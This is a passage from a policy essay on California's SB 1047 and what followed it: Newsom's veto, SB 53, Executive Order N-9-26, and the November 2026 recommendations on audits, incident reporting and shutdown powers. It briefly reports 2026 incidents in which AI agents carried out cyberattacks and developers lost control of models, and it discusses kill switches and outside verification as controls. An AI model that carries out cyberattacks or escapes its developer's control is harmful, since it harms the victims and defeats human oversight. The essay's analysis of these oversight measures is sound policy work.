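The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported SB 1047, but called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They wrote on 7 August, about a week before Wiener's amendments, when the state could still have sought penalties without showing harm. By their standard, the enrolled bill was weaker than the minimum in this respect.

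SB 1047 and AB 2930, another California AI bill, both lost enforcement powers that year. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, legislators limited AB 2930's rules on biased automated decisions to employment and gave the Attorney General no role in enforcing them.

Opponents found the same bill too harsh. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. This was also before the amendments, so the firm was not judging the final penalties. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, on 19 August. They welcomed the flexibility and clarity that the amendments added but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024)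 urged a veto three days later and called the requirements "premature".

Both groups had reasonable objections. The duties to hire an auditor and publish the report were clear, but a company that did neither would have owed no compute-based penalty unless harm or an imminent threat followed. Whether a safeguard was good enough was much harder to judge, and a company that got it wrong could have owed $13.9 million and damages if an injury followed. Removing the harm-or-threat condition altogether would have satisfied the first group but made the second group's complaint much stronger. A fixed fine for missing or unpublished audits would have enforced the clear duties without penalising anyone for a reasonable mistake about how to make a model safe.

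## Why Newsom vetoed the bill and what he asked for later

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to its general design and took no side in the argument over enforcement. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating the Board of Frontier Models, but he did not mention the annual audit, the published reports or the penalties. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, and took no account of where a system was used. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security and was not based on evidence. Some of these objections also apply to the audits and penalties.

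### Selecting models by size and cost

Newsom said a key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to build a model or on the system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.

The best support for this comes from biology. In June 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the bill's threshold. Nobody has shown that ESM3 is dangerous, but a similar model might help someone design a toxin, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. Cost soon looked like a poor guide too. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, less than 6 per cent of the bill's $100 million minimum, and V3 competed with some of the best American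 models of the time.

The main argument for a threshold based on size is that a developer can calculate a model's size in advance. SB 1047's duties began before training, when nobody could yet measure the model's risk. A rule based on actual risk would also require testing every model, including those of small start-ups, to find out whether the rule applied. Wiener had limited the bill to the most expensive models partly to spare such companies. After the veto, he complained that Newsom was criticising the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

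That is a good defence of having a threshold, but a weaker one of applying a single high threshold to every kind of model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used two thresholds. Companies had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. The Legislature could have done something similar.

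Newsom later accepted a compute threshold. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it applies its stricter duties only to developers above a revenue threshold.

### How the coverage objection affects audits and penalties

The objection about small models applies to the audits and penalties. The developer of a cheap model would not have needed an auditor, and the Attorney General could not have sought the compute-based penalty from that developer even after a catastrophe.

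The penalty formula would also have worked poorly for such models. If the bill had covered a model that cost $5.6 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been $560,000 for a first violation and $1.68 million for a later one. An audit at the $2 million assumed earlier would have cost more than a third as much as the model's training compute, compared with 1.4 per cent for the $139 million model. To meet Newsom's objection sensibly, the Legislature would therefore have needed a different basis for the penalty and probably a simpler audit.

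His concern about false security also applies to the audits, perhaps more than to anything else in the bill. People who read that a large developer had received a favourable audit might have concluded that its model was safe, when the auditor had mainly checked the company's conduct. They might also have assumed that someone was checking smaller developers.

But Newsom gave no evidence that people would be misled in this way, and the same objection applies to almost any law that deals with part of a problem. The state could have reduced the risk by requiring a plain statement of what the audit did not cover. The veto avoided the risk that people would misunderstand compulsory audit reports, but it left the public with less information about the large developers.

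### Where a system is used

Newsom also criticised the bill because its standards did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that the bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The California Chamber of Commerce had similarly argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

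This approach works well for many harms. A model needs less scrutiny when it recommends films than when it decides who gets a mortgage, and a regulator can write separate rules for lenders. The approach works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A person seeking help with a biological weapon could ask a general-purpose chatbot, and thieves who stole a model's weights could use them for anything, even if the developer had chosen only low-risk uses for the model.

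The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and separate duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. SB 1047 would have addressed only the risks from the most capable models, but it would not have prevented California from passing other laws on high-risk uses. Newsom noted in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month.

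Newsom's remark about basic functions overstated what the bill would have required. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would not have needed an audit. The model's developer would have needed one audit a year, however many products other companies built on the model. The remark is fairer about a developer that used a covered model only for routine internal work, because that developer would still have needed an annual audit.

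### The demand for empirical evidence

Newsom's broadest objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain what such an analysis would include, but he seems to have meant evidence about what models can do and how quickly that is changing. He wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology.

Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill, and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The support of experts such as Bengio and Hinton shows that the concern was serious, but not that a $100 million threshold or a yearly audit was the right response. There was little direct evidence about either in 2024.

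The bill provided for yearly revisions of its compute thresholds and audit rules. Newsom praised the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute for developing evidence-based guidance, but did not mention that the bill required the state's audit rules to be consistent with that guidance.

The audits would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, because the published reports would have shown where companies' precautions tended to fail. The Legislature could have used those findings to revise the law. A cautious governor might still have preferred to require publication first and audits later, since a bad standard can be hard to remove once companies have spent money to meet it. California took roughly that approach with SB 53.

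### What Newsom accepted

Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

SB 1047's penalties could have failed Newsom's own test of severe and clear consequences, although he did not make this argument. The amounts were hard to predict, and the harm-or-threat condition excluded many violations. He could reasonably have asked the Legislature for fixed penalties with fewer conditions. That would have made the bill stricter, and many of those urging a veto would have liked it even less.

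### The opponents' case and the lobbying

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules for AI risks that bear on national security. Wiener answered that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He added that a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters to another state, because the bill applied to developers doing business in California.

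The second reply addresses companies moving their offices, but not the possibility that a company would release its best models later in California or spend less on developing them. Still, an audit cost little compared with training a covered model. Fear of being sued for failing to take reasonable care would have been a more plausible reason to do either.

Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill if it reached him in its existing form. They feared it would harm the state's innovation economy and saw no clear public benefit or sound evidence for it. In her earlier letter to Wiener, Lofgren had also argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms, such as misinformation and discrimination. Newsom's veto message resembles these letters more than OpenAI's letter. He also made the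 argument about evidence and listed deepfakes and misinformation among the risks that other bills addressed, but he rejected the view that California should leave national security risks to the federal government.

Before the veto, at a Salesforce conference on 17 September, Newsom also said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He did not mention open-source models in the veto message and referred only in general terms to the danger of curtailing innovation.

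News reports at the time described heavy lobbying against the bill by technology companies and investors. Politico reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist who was a close friend of Newsom. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill, as did a similar number of actors, writers and directors. The opponents' lobbying may have changed his mind, or he may have already agreed with them.

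### The expert group's report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with a group of experts on rules for advanced AI. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

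According to a campaign group's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Newsom's experts studied how to govern powerful foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, rather than every application of AI. They concentrated on large models, as SB 1047 had, although Newsom had faulted the bill for doing so and for ignoring where people used the models.

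They supported third-party risk assessment, because outsiders can find problems that a developer misses or prefers not to publicise. They also favoured legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, since a company might otherwise suspend their accounts or sue them. This kind of outside assessment was closer to a model evaluation than to SB 1047's compliance audit.

The experts considered training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but thought it best to combine it with other measures. That supports Newsom's view that SB 1047's test was too narrow, though not the stronger suggestion that size should have no role.

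CalMatters reported that the draft neither supported nor opposed any pending bill. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers and assess whether companies should have to tell the government when they develop AI with dangerous capabilities. Both ideas had been part of SB 1047 in some form. Wiener praised the draft and began working out which recommendations he could add to SB 53.

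Other supporters of strict rules were less satisfied. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025) reports that some safety groups welcomed proposals such as third-party audits of a model's risks, while critics wanted tougher compliance rules. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* argues that real guardrails must make companies liable for the harm their products cause. On that view, the experts had done little to develop Newsom's promise of clear and enforceable consequences.

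The Legislature then passed SB 53 without compulsory audits. The next year, SB 813 revived the proposal for outside assessment but left it voluntary. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a California Senate press release that it put one of the main recommendations of the Governor's experts into law.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom went further with a new order on 18 September 2026, nine days after he signed SB 813. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

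In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, Newsom cited 2026 incidents with AI agents and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons, the kind of evidence he had found missing in 2024. He also repeated that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure he had used in the veto message to explain why he took regulation of the industry so seriously. This time he went on to argue that innovation and economic growth were "fully compatible" with sensible rules.

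Part of the order moved up the deadlines in that month's two laws on AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency must now publish criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier, and finish its work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier.

Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise him on whether four possible changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

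- large developers would have designated verification organizations on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations;
- those organizations would independently verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- frontier models would have a "kill switch", which an outside organization would keep checking;
- developers would have to report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

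The first two go further than SB 1047's audit. An auditor working on site could question a skipped test before a model's release rather than months afterwards, but would also find it harder to stay independent. American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that some of its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. A private evaluator paid by the developer would have more reason to be accommodating than those examiners, who were public employees.

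Another difficulty with the proposal for verified frameworks was that a verification organization would decide which standards were good enough. SB 1047 would have left that decision to a state agency and the courts.

Newsom's four questions did not include penalties, although the agency was free to advise on other subjects.

### The recommendations of November 2026

The agency released an 85-page report on 18 November 2026 after consulting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main recommendations, and *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), a republished CalMatters article, lists more.

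| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | A compliance audit every year | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Auditors' qualifications | Left to the agency's rules | A state licence, which the state could revoke |
| Choice of auditor | The developer | Consider having state officials assign evaluations |
| Safety standards | Reasonable care, under the developer's own protocol | Baseline standards set by the state |
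| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to carry one out | The developer must demonstrate this, and the state could order one in an emergency |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including some contractors and advisers | Extend existing protection to contractors and former employees |
| Using AI to develop AI | No specific rule | Disclosure of the computing power used, and state power to impose limits |

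The recommendations bring back compulsory outside checks, fast incident reporting and the shutdown requirement, and are stricter than SB 1047 on all three. Newsom had criticised the 2024 bill for applying strict standards regardless of how a model was used. The agency now proposed checks that would begin during training, before anyone used the model.

Having the state assign auditors would address a weakness in SB 1047. Rif Saurous of METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face incident, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The Gujarat trial gives the idea some support, but the agency recommended only that the state consider it. In a comment reprinted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that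 the agency had left the Legislature to decide who pays auditors and who selects them.

The Governor's office chose the comments on that page, and almost all are favourable. In one, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, agreed with a recommendation that a company that spends heavily on AI research should count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would bring back spending as a measure and restore part of SB 1047's coverage that SB 53's revenue test had removed. Newsom had questioned such measures in 2024.

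Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. SB 1047 would have begun work on CalCompute, but without this funding. A percentage surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a quick one, so the state would need to set a firm minimum for the work auditors do.

Under the published recommendations, the state could order a shutdown or revoke an auditor's licence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also mentioned a power to require corrective action. Neither the Governor's three headline proposals nor the CalMatters list includes a new fine for developers or a return to penalties based on compute cost, though the full 85-page report may contain such a change. If it doesn't, SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation would still apply to its existing duties,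 and the Legislature would have to decide what a developer should pay for refusing an audit.

A shutdown order could cost a large company far more than any of these fines, but it would be an excessive response to a late report or a missing signature. Regulators usually need smaller penalties for ordinary violations, partly because companies may doubt that officials will use the largest one.

In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The state was already trying to hold a developer responsible for its models' behaviour, but without the penalties and reporting duties that SB 1047 would have created.

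### Bills and a possible special session

Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but he did not name them. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, mentions Senator Josh Becker's bill to "pace" AI development and Senator McNerney's plan for safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could begin preparing for laws he expected to pass within months.

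Newsom wanted the Legislature to act in a special session so the laws could take effect sooner. As of 1 December, nobody had called one. Wolffe thought Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was more likely to call one, because new legislators would not take their seats until 7 December. Newsom denied trying to influence his successor.

Newsom's motives are again open to more than one reading. The incidents of 2026 gave him a strong reason to change his position, and he had said in 2024 that California must not wait for a catastrophe. He was also nearing the end of his term, voters were increasingly worried about AI, and many people expected him to run for president.

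Becerra promised to start work with the Legislature in January on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought it very possible that California would pass such a law early in 2027. Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", but he did not say whether the companies would choose and pay the independent verifiers.
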